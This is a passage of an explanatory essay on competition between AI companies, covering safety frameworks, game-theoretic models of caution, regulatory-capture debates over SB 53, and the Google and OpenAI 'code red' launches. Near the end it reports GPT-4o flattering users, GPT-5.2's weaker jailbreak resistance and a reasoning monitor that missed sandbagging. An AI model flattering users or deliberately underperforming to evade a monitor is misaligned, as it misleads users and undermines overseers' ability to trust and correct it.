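The timing, however, suggests that governments had a lot to do with companies adopting safety frameworks. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, it had three to study. More than half of the frameworks that existed in November 2025 had been published that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first versions in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. Their promise to governments explains this timing better than a wish to match Anthropic does.

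Besides Mistral and Zhipu, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names four signatories that have not published the framework they promised: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

Copying may have played a part, since other companies promised in Seoul to write much the same kind of document that Anthropic had published. But METR had proposed the idea before any company adopted it, and several of the thirteen, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Naver, were hardly defending themselves against Anthropic's chatbot. The spread of frameworks is good evidence that a safety practice can become normal across an industry, but much weaker evidence that defensive responses caused this.

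The frameworks also have less in common than their number suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. The median company scored 18 percent, while a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent. If firms routinely copied practices that proved feasible, that gap should be small.

The gap between the best practices and the typical company is widest in how companies organise their oversight of risk. A company that combined the best practices would score 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Companies could borrow oversight practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits, and Anthropic has a senior executive responsible for its framework, but most companies have copied neither. Some of the best promises may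 be hard to copy, or may come from companies that face little pressure to keep them.

Some practices disappeared. OpenAI's first framework set up work on finding new kinds of risk, but nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on this and none scored above 10 percent. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example of how much AI would have to speed up AI research before the company considered it dangerous.

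Firms seem much more willing to adopt a safety framework than to copy the most demanding parts of rivals' frameworks. They were just as selective in keeping earlier voluntary commitments. A study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on protecting their models from theft. However, a thinner framework does not necessarily mean weaker practice, and the largest companies' frameworks had grown in scope by 2026.

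Anthropic expects the race to become harder. It doubts that a company can meet the strictest security standards alone, and cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firms can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026, when the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Any rival that treats Anthropic as the standard can now match it without making that promise.

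### When caution pays

Whether firms match each other's caution depends on what each gains by it. Askell and colleagues describe the choice as a game in which two companies either develop AI responsibly or cut corners. The following payoffs to one of them are illustrative:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

If the company is sure whether its rival will be careful or cut corners, it does best by doing the same. Otherwise, let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival being careful. Being careful is then worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and cutting corners is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the company does better by being careful when *p* is above one half.

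Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make caution more attractive:

- **High trust:** the company thinks its rival is more likely to be careful, so *p* is higher.
- **Shared upside:** both gain more when both are careful, so the 10 is higher.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses less by being careful alone, so the 2 is higher.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by exploiting a careful rival, so the 8 is lower.
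- **Shared downside:** both do worse when both cut corners, so the 4 is lower.

In the example, any one of four payoff changes would reduce the trust the company needs from one half to one third: raising the 10 to 12, raising the 2 to 3, cutting the 8 to 6, or cutting the 4 to 3. Fudenberg and Koh's later result that firms restrain themselves when racing is dangerous enough is a case of shared downside.

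A rival's strong release can make things worse, because a company gains more by cutting corners when the leaders are close together, as in the race model. If the payoff for cutting corners while the rival stays careful rises from 8 to 12, the company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. The race to the top then stops, even though both companies would still prefer the 10 each they get when both are careful to the 4 each they get when both cut corners.

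Companies also need evidence to trust each other. A company that can show it is careful gives its rival a reason to be careful in return, and both care and suspicion can reinforce themselves this way. Published frameworks should help, but a rival learns little from one that says what a company "may" do. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

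Other industries have tried to enforce good practice themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up an organisation that inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

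A penalty changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a regulator fines any company that cuts corners, and the fine lowers its payoff by 2 in the example. The 8 becomes 6 and the 4 becomes 2, so caution is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful.

### Wanting rivals to pay too

A careful company would gain from a fine for carelessness, because only its careless rivals would pay it. So a firm that pays for a precaution has a reason to want a law requiring everyone to take it. If a threatened incumbent brings its precautions into a new market and then lobbies for such a law, its defensive response could raise the standard for the whole industry.

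In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, the closer a newcomer's safety limit is to the established company's, the more data the newcomer needs to overtake that company. A common limit would therefore remove the advantage a newcomer gets from being less careful.

In 2018, Microsoft called for a law requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that a company may want to build safeguards against misuse, but that these may not be worth their cost if the law does not hold companies responsible for the harm. Microsoft's request is therefore a good example of a company wanting a common rule, though nothing in their account suggests that a particular rival's product prompted it.

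A firm can also want a rule because it would hurt rivals more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Its public statements may look the same whatever its motive. The details of the rule are better evidence, especially whether small competitors have to follow it. California's heaviest duties, for instance, apply only to large developers, so they can hold the largest companies to the same requirements but do little to stop a small, careless newcomer.

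A careful firm can also remove its disadvantage by becoming less careful. That is quicker than waiting for a law, and a firm that has just lost customers to a rival may not want to wait. In its 2026 revision, Anthropic called for common standards and weakened its own promise. It now publishes one set of mitigations that it plans to pursue whatever others do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.

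## The case that safety commitments serve the incumbents' market position

People who hold the third position suspect that Anthropic calls for common standards to keep newcomers out of the market, since a leading developer can afford safety rules that a newcomer cannot. More firms could then adopt a safety norm, and it could become law, even if it did more for profits than for the public. Anthropic may also have an innocent motive, since a careful company does not want to lose customers to careless ones.

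### Why a firm might want to be regulated

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that industries with political influence seldom ask the government for cash because new firms would enter to claim a share of the money. Keeping new firms out is worth more, so he expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

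In one of his cases, railroads turned to state regulation around 1930 as a new technology, the truck, was taking their freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, so concern for the roads cannot explain the difference.

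Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. The limits were tighter where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best. They were looser where more farms had trucks and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half the variation between states. The effect of road quality suggests that legislators also cared about road damage, so both the railroads' interest and the public's could shape the same rule.

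Many later readers, including the economist Sam Peltzman, find Stigler's "as a rule" too strong. Peltzman thinks a regulation can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, as *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. American drug approval is one example, because established companies can handle its costs far better than small innovators. Stigler also saw that politics can help small firms. The government gave the smallest refineries oil import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent.

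Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from raising costs for everyone in its market, including itself, when the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a compulsory test adds $10 per customer to small rivals' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the market price rises by $6. The dominant firm then earns $5 more per customer, whether or not the test makes anyone safer. If customers would rather go without the product than pay more, the price rises less and the strategy may fail. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

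Such a rule still needs public support. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal rules and being surprised that some industries feared losing rules that were costly to them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriches the bootleggers.

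In AI, the Baptists would be safety researchers and campaigners, and the bootleggers would be the leading developers. California's SB 53 had support from AI safety groups, labour groups and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025). But unlike bootleggers, who ignore the closing law, Anthropic has to obey SB 53. A single AI company may also employ both kinds of supporter, which makes its motives harder to judge than those of two separate groups.

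### How a fixed cost shuts out small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, because a company needs evaluators, lawyers and security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $20 million a year, and each company's profit before that cost is 20 percent of its revenue. The market has one large firm, one mid-sized firm and ten small ones. If the small firms close, half of their revenue goes to the large firm, and the rest is lost because those customers stop paying for AI. The amounts below are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year.

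| | Large firm | Mid-sized firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20,000 | 600 | 50 |
| Profit without the rule | 4,000 | 120 | 10 |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Profit if every firm must comply | 4,030 | 100 | −10, so it closes |
| Profit if firms with revenue below 500 are exempt | 3,980 | 100 | 10 |

If every firm must comply, the large firm pays $20 million but picks up $250 million in revenue from firms that close, earning $50 million in profit. It ends up $30 million better off even if the rule does nothing for safety. The large firm profits from the rule as long as it gains more than a fifth of the small firms' revenue.

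The exemption reverses this result. The small firms keep their customers, and the large firm loses $20 million. If the large firm still supports the rule, it may believe in the rule, hope to avoid a stricter one, or want to burden the mid-sized firm, whose compliance cost is more than thirty times as large a share of revenue. A growing firm also has a reason to stay just below the threshold. Without the rule, it would earn $100 million on $500 million in revenue. With the rule, it would need $600 million in revenue to earn the same amount.

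Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives some idea of the size of such effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several studies of it. One found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent, and another found that firms stored 26 percent less data while their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These averages are modest, but the burden fell on small firms, and the resulting market concentration benefited large ones. The review therefore favours reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

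Frontier AI differs from data protection because entering the market is already expensive. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply. A company that can pay for such a run can probably afford to publish a safety framework. Compliance costs are more likely to keep firms out if the rules require a licence or expensive outside audits, or if they also apply to much smaller models.

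### The charge against the leading developers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks has an interest too, since venture capitalists invest in start-ups.

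By August 2026 David Sacks was warning against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would queue for approval while China accepted no such delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize".

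The libertarian magazine Reason had made a similar argument in 2025, after Amodei wrote an essay against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its article, *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, urged scepticism whenever the head of an incumbent firm asks for more regulation. It argued that Amodei's proposals would reduce competition for Anthropic at the expense of innovation, security and consumers. But Amodei mainly asked for a national transparency standard, and one of the critics Reason quoted, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". The critics mainly objected to leaving regulation to the states, where some proposals included audits and criminal penalties.

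Safety rules could hurt open-weight competitors the most. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it cannot withdraw them or update the safeguards, so a rule requiring developers to keep control of their models would in effect ban open-weight ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights later. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. This competition gave established American developers a commercial reason to want limits on open weights.

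Many technology companies opposed such limits in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said open weights let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

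The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, signed later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's signature suggests that not every company with closed models wants restrictions on open ones.

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, applied the argument to safety norms. After the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in July 2026, the company replied that the grading penalised open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral's warning about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral said that open models under independent scrutiny are "the check on that concentration of power".

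Mistral's objection is fair if graders reward controls that only the owner of a closed model can apply. But Mistral did not explain in its reply why it had still not published the full safety framework it promised in Seoul. A company can test an open model before releasing it and publish the results, and these tests matter more because the company cannot recall the model. Independent scrutiny after release may also come too late if a model can help someone build a weapon.

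### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic says it designs its proposals to do the opposite of what Sacks alleges. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that the company tries to slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said that Anthropic favours stricter tests for the most capable models, and that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the leaders while others caught up.

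He rejected the idea that regulation always concentrates power. He argued that courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, because fair procedures limit what powerful individuals can do. He thought AI concentrates power mainly because better models need more compute, and that open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report serious safety incidents and publish a short report on each model. The short report covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. That should cost very little, so Amodei's error does not support the claim that SB 53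 shuts out start-ups.

Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic itself proposed an early version of the exemption. By then its revenue was running at $7 billion a year, far above the threshold. He adds that start-ups are among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want many start-ups as customers building apps on Claude and still want few that train competing models.

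Critics can also point out that SB 53 requires little that Anthropic was not already doing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that large technology firms often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to meet them. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before California required one, so it gave up little by supporting the law. But the law is not an effective barrier to its large rivals, since most of them also had frameworks and the rest could easily afford one.

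Anthropic's proposals of July 2026 are a harder case. In its response to the open letter, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. It asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

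The testing rule would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but the other two measures would mostly hold back its competitors. Amodei defends those two on national security grounds, because he fears that an authoritarian government could gain permanent military superiority through AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya replies in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that keeping a capability out of the wrong state's hands may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument". The timing doesn't settle whether Anthropic was reacting to the rival model Kimi K3. The company says it had consistently advocated all three measures. If so, Kimi K3 prompted the statement but not the policy.

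### Telling capture from sincere concern

A firm's motive and a rule's effect are separate questions. Drug approval may favour large companies and still keep dangerous drugs off the market. A well-intentioned rule can also fail. Yandle describes how American regulators required catalytic converters to make cars cleaner. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so some drivers used leaded petrol instead. That ruined the converters and caused more pollution than a modest change to the engines would have.

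Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is reassuring about regulation in general, but less so about frontier AI, which has only a few competitors, so losing one or two would matter much more.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings are sincere. He notes that many heads of AI companies gave them before they had companies to protect, and that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to promote regulation.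 It is much weaker evidence about the motives behind any particular bill, since a firm can fear AI as sincerely as Yandle's Baptists opposed alcohol and still prefer the version of a rule that hurts its rivals most.

The details of what a firm supports are more informative. Capture does not easily explain support for exemptions that help new competitors, or for a rule that burdens the supporter more than its rivals, especially if the rule goes beyond what the supporter already does. By these standards, Anthropic's support for the SB 53 exemption counts in its favour, its support for the law's disclosure duties counts for little, and its position on distillation is consistent with both explanations. Better evidence would be a firm's support for outside audits that could delay its own releases, or a market leader's support for a limit that applied only to the leader.

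Who would run the system also matters. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), its reviews would start out voluntary but could become a condition for entering the market. A body that decides who may sell a model has the power over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. If incumbents pay for it and write its tests, it will need stronger safeguards than a law that only requires companies to publish information.

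Many researchers worry about the opposite kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to get weak rules or none. This was the main fear among the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Weak rules can also serve incumbents, who keep their freedom while appearing to be regulated. Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, makes this complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, because it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of capture, but because he thinks its rules would do too much. A company's support for regulation therefore proves neither charge, and each proposal has to be judged by whom it burdens and which risks it reduces.

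*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the heads of the leading laboratories had called for slower development, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily before the government acted. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election ploy. A company that slowed down alone, to its own disadvantage, would be hard to accuse of capture, but a refusal would not prove the charge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, a firm that would gladly slow down with its rival still does better to keep racing if the rival won't stop. Such a firm would ask for a common rule and refuse to slow down alone, as would a firm that wanted to shut out its competitors.

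## Does hurrying to match a rival reduce safety work?

A firm that won't slow down unless its rivals do could still keep up its safety work while it hurries. Google and OpenAI have each declared an internal "code red" emergency over the other's product, Google in December 2022 because of ChatGPT and OpenAI in December 2025 because of Gemini 3. Comparing what each company did before and after its rival's release gives some idea of how hurrying affected its safety work.

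### Google's "code red" of 2022

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints the newspaper's account.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI plans. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council after ChatGPT's release that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to get Google's AI out. Jen Gennai, who led the group that checked products against Google's ethical principles, later told her staff that Walker had asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

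The New York Times obtained a slide presentation with Google's plans for 2023, which included more than 20 new products and a review process called the "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. Development teams would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

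Google planned to lower its standards more for some products than for others. Deccan Herald's partial reprint of the newspaper's report lists accuracy, safety and removing misinformation as priorities for the planned demonstration of a search chatbot. For other products, Google meant to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

Gennai made a similar distinction at a meeting with her group in December. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. Products still needed 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports this, reprinting a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees.

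Legal review sped up too. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that lawyers could start and finish reviewing a new feature in a day. Features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and gave it first to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). That month, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

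Accounts of what happened to the risk evaluation conflict. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She said she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

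She does not deny in either statement that the reviewers thought Bard was unready. The dispute is over whether their advice reached the people who decided to launch. If it did, Google's leaders knowingly took a risk that their own specialists had advised against. It would be worse if it did not, because they would then have decided without knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

Google's account deserves some weight because a limited launch exposes fewer people to a faulty chatbot and lets a company repair mistakes before they spread. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive the faults of products called "experiments". According to Goldman, Pichai has since said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out.

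Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later published a harsher account from a former employee, who said that colleagues who wanted to examine Bard's data were turned down because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google said this was one former employee's view and did not accurately describe how it launches products. The source was anonymous and the claim is hard to check, so it adds little to the reports based on recordings and documents.

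Some of the problems with Google's safety work in early 2023 predated ChatGPT. The company had pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, about two years earlier, and many employees told Bloomberg that this was the turning point. Most ethics reviews were voluntary. The AI ethics team lost at least three members in January 2023, but Google and its parent company were then cutting about 12,000 jobs. The clearest effects of the rivalry are therefore the new review route, the lower fairness score and the earlier date.

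Microsoft moved most of an ethics team to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to Communications Today. It laid off the rest of the team in mid-March 2023, after releasing its Bing chatbot about six weeks ahead of Google's Bard. Because most of the team had moved before ChatGPT's release, the race to release chatbots may not fully explain the team's closure. Microsoft said hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics.

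A firm can evidently feel pressure to hurry even when it has little existing business to protect. Microsoft was the challenger in search and had far less to defend than Google, but one of its executives, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He expected the first company with a product to win in the long term.

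### OpenAI's "code red" of 2025

Three years later, OpenAI was the company defending a lead. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. It also reported that Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate customers, and that OpenAI might be unable to pay for the computing contracts it had signed if it kept losing ground. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying of competitors, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

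On 1 December Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI paused its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he also asked staff to delay work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can usually do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, so this response to competition may have postponed some risk. But there is no sign that OpenAI delayed the agents for safety reasons or used the time to test them.

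OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days. 9to5Mac had earlier relayed reports that the emergency would bring the next upgrade forward, with a release planned for 9 December.

OpenAI denied that the emergency had set the release date, and most of the work probably did come earlier. But the Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the release to improve the model. Both accounts can be true, since a company can spend months on a model and still refuse its staff a few more weeks to work on it.

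The employees' reason was reportedly quality, and the Journal did not mention safety. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing, according to Search Engine Journal. A hurried release could explain the poor writing, but so could a focus on spreadsheets and code.

More worryingly, Altman wrote in his memo that he wanted to improve ChatGPT's training through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback and users' choices between two answers. OpenAI had relied heavily on such signals for GPT-4o, a model that users loved and that flattered them. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Some users became delusional or manic during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families of people who died by suicide or became delusional sued the company. How far the chatbot caused these breakdowns is still in dispute.

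OpenAI says it has since changed its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. But a threatened company had strong reason to return to this method. It had produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase in daily use, and Altman's memo linked it directly to the ranking in which Gemini had pulled ahead. Competition can thus make a model less safe by changing what the company trains it to do, even if the company doesn't shorten testing.

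GPT-5.2 is a poor test of whether hurrying reduces safety work, because OpenAI had largely finished it before the memo. A model trained afterwards, such as the one OpenAI planned for January 2026, would be a better test.

### Did testing shrink between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2?

OpenAI published a safety report with each model. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared six days before Google released Gemini 3, and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) appeared in the middle of the emergency. The second report is much fuller than the first, the opposite of what we would expect if the emergency had severely reduced OpenAI's testing.

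| | GPT-5.1 (12 November) | GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the previous model | 97 | 29 |
| Groups of baseline tests | 3 | 10 |
| Dangerous capabilities | One paragraph | Detailed tests, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| Version tested for cybersecurity and self-improvement | Near-final | Final |

The three groups of tests for GPT-5.1 covered forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and requests that include images. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI added more tests, including ones for deception, factual errors, bias and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails or other data. The contents list in the first published version of the report also includes cybersecurity evaluations from outside the company. Testing the final version of a model is also better practice, since a near-final model can behave differently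 from the released one.

However, this comparison favors GPT-5.2, because OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as a modest update, referred readers to its earlier report on GPT-5 for the rest, and explained little of what it had tested. Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of the categories. OpenAI would probably have published a fuller report for a more substantial model even if it had hurried, and a list of tests does not show how long people spent on them or how hard they tried to make the model fail.

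OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 with known weaknesses. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* cites figures from OpenAI's report showing that GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, stayed safe on 87.8 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 97.6 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant. The newer model failed about five times as often. OpenAI blamed some of the failures on its automatic grader and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. It had also removed the examples that all its models handled safely, so both failure rates are higher than they would be on the full test.

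On the day of the release, Fidji Simo told reporters that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety", Kahn reported. OpenAI's results support this claim for the examples she gave (self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance), but not for jailbreaks of the faster version.

OpenAI had accepted similar weaknesses a month earlier with GPT-5.1. That model did somewhat worse than its predecessors on emotional reliance in the company's difficult test conversations, and its slower version also did worse on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. OpenAI launched it anyway and promised improvements. Releasing a model with known regressions was already normal there before the "code red" over Gemini 3, so the "code red" cannot have caused the habit.

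Some of the added tests give less assurance than their number suggests. GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly on tests of whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in data, but OpenAI took the test examples from the same collection it had used for training. OpenAI acknowledged that the results therefore do not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

OpenAI reported other results only in April 2026, more than four months after releasing GPT-5.2, when it added a section on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Detection was somewhat harder with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5. In particular, the monitor missed cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. OpenAI used methods that researchers published in 2025 and 2026, so it may not have had them ready in December, but people had been using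 the model for months before the company reported the problem.

By then OpenAI was describing more extensive preparation for new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions the company's full suite of safety evaluations, targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The "code red" may have affected the schedule in December, but it did not permanently shorten the list of tests.

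### An experiment on falling behind

Company cases have no control group, since nobody can observe how firms would have acted in December 2025 without Gemini 3. An experiment can at least give many people the same choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, participants recruited online played companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

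In each round, each player in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

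The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

These rules reward a tiny lead enormously. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. A player who chooses Unsafe once has a 10 percent chance of a setback. The average earnings for one player are then:

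| | Rival always Safe | Rival Unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| Player always Safe | 59 | 8.6 |
| Player Unsafe once | 99 | 54 |

One unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival. If both players choose Unsafe in the same round (the bottom right cell), both end up with less than if they had stayed safe, but a player who stays safe while the rival does not loses almost everything.

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent in the group with a 10 percent maximum risk, and about 56 percent in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, although the researchers had predicted it would make people more careful. Participants' general taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

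The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would choose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is a small-scale example of a defensive response, and it is the most convincing result in the paper.

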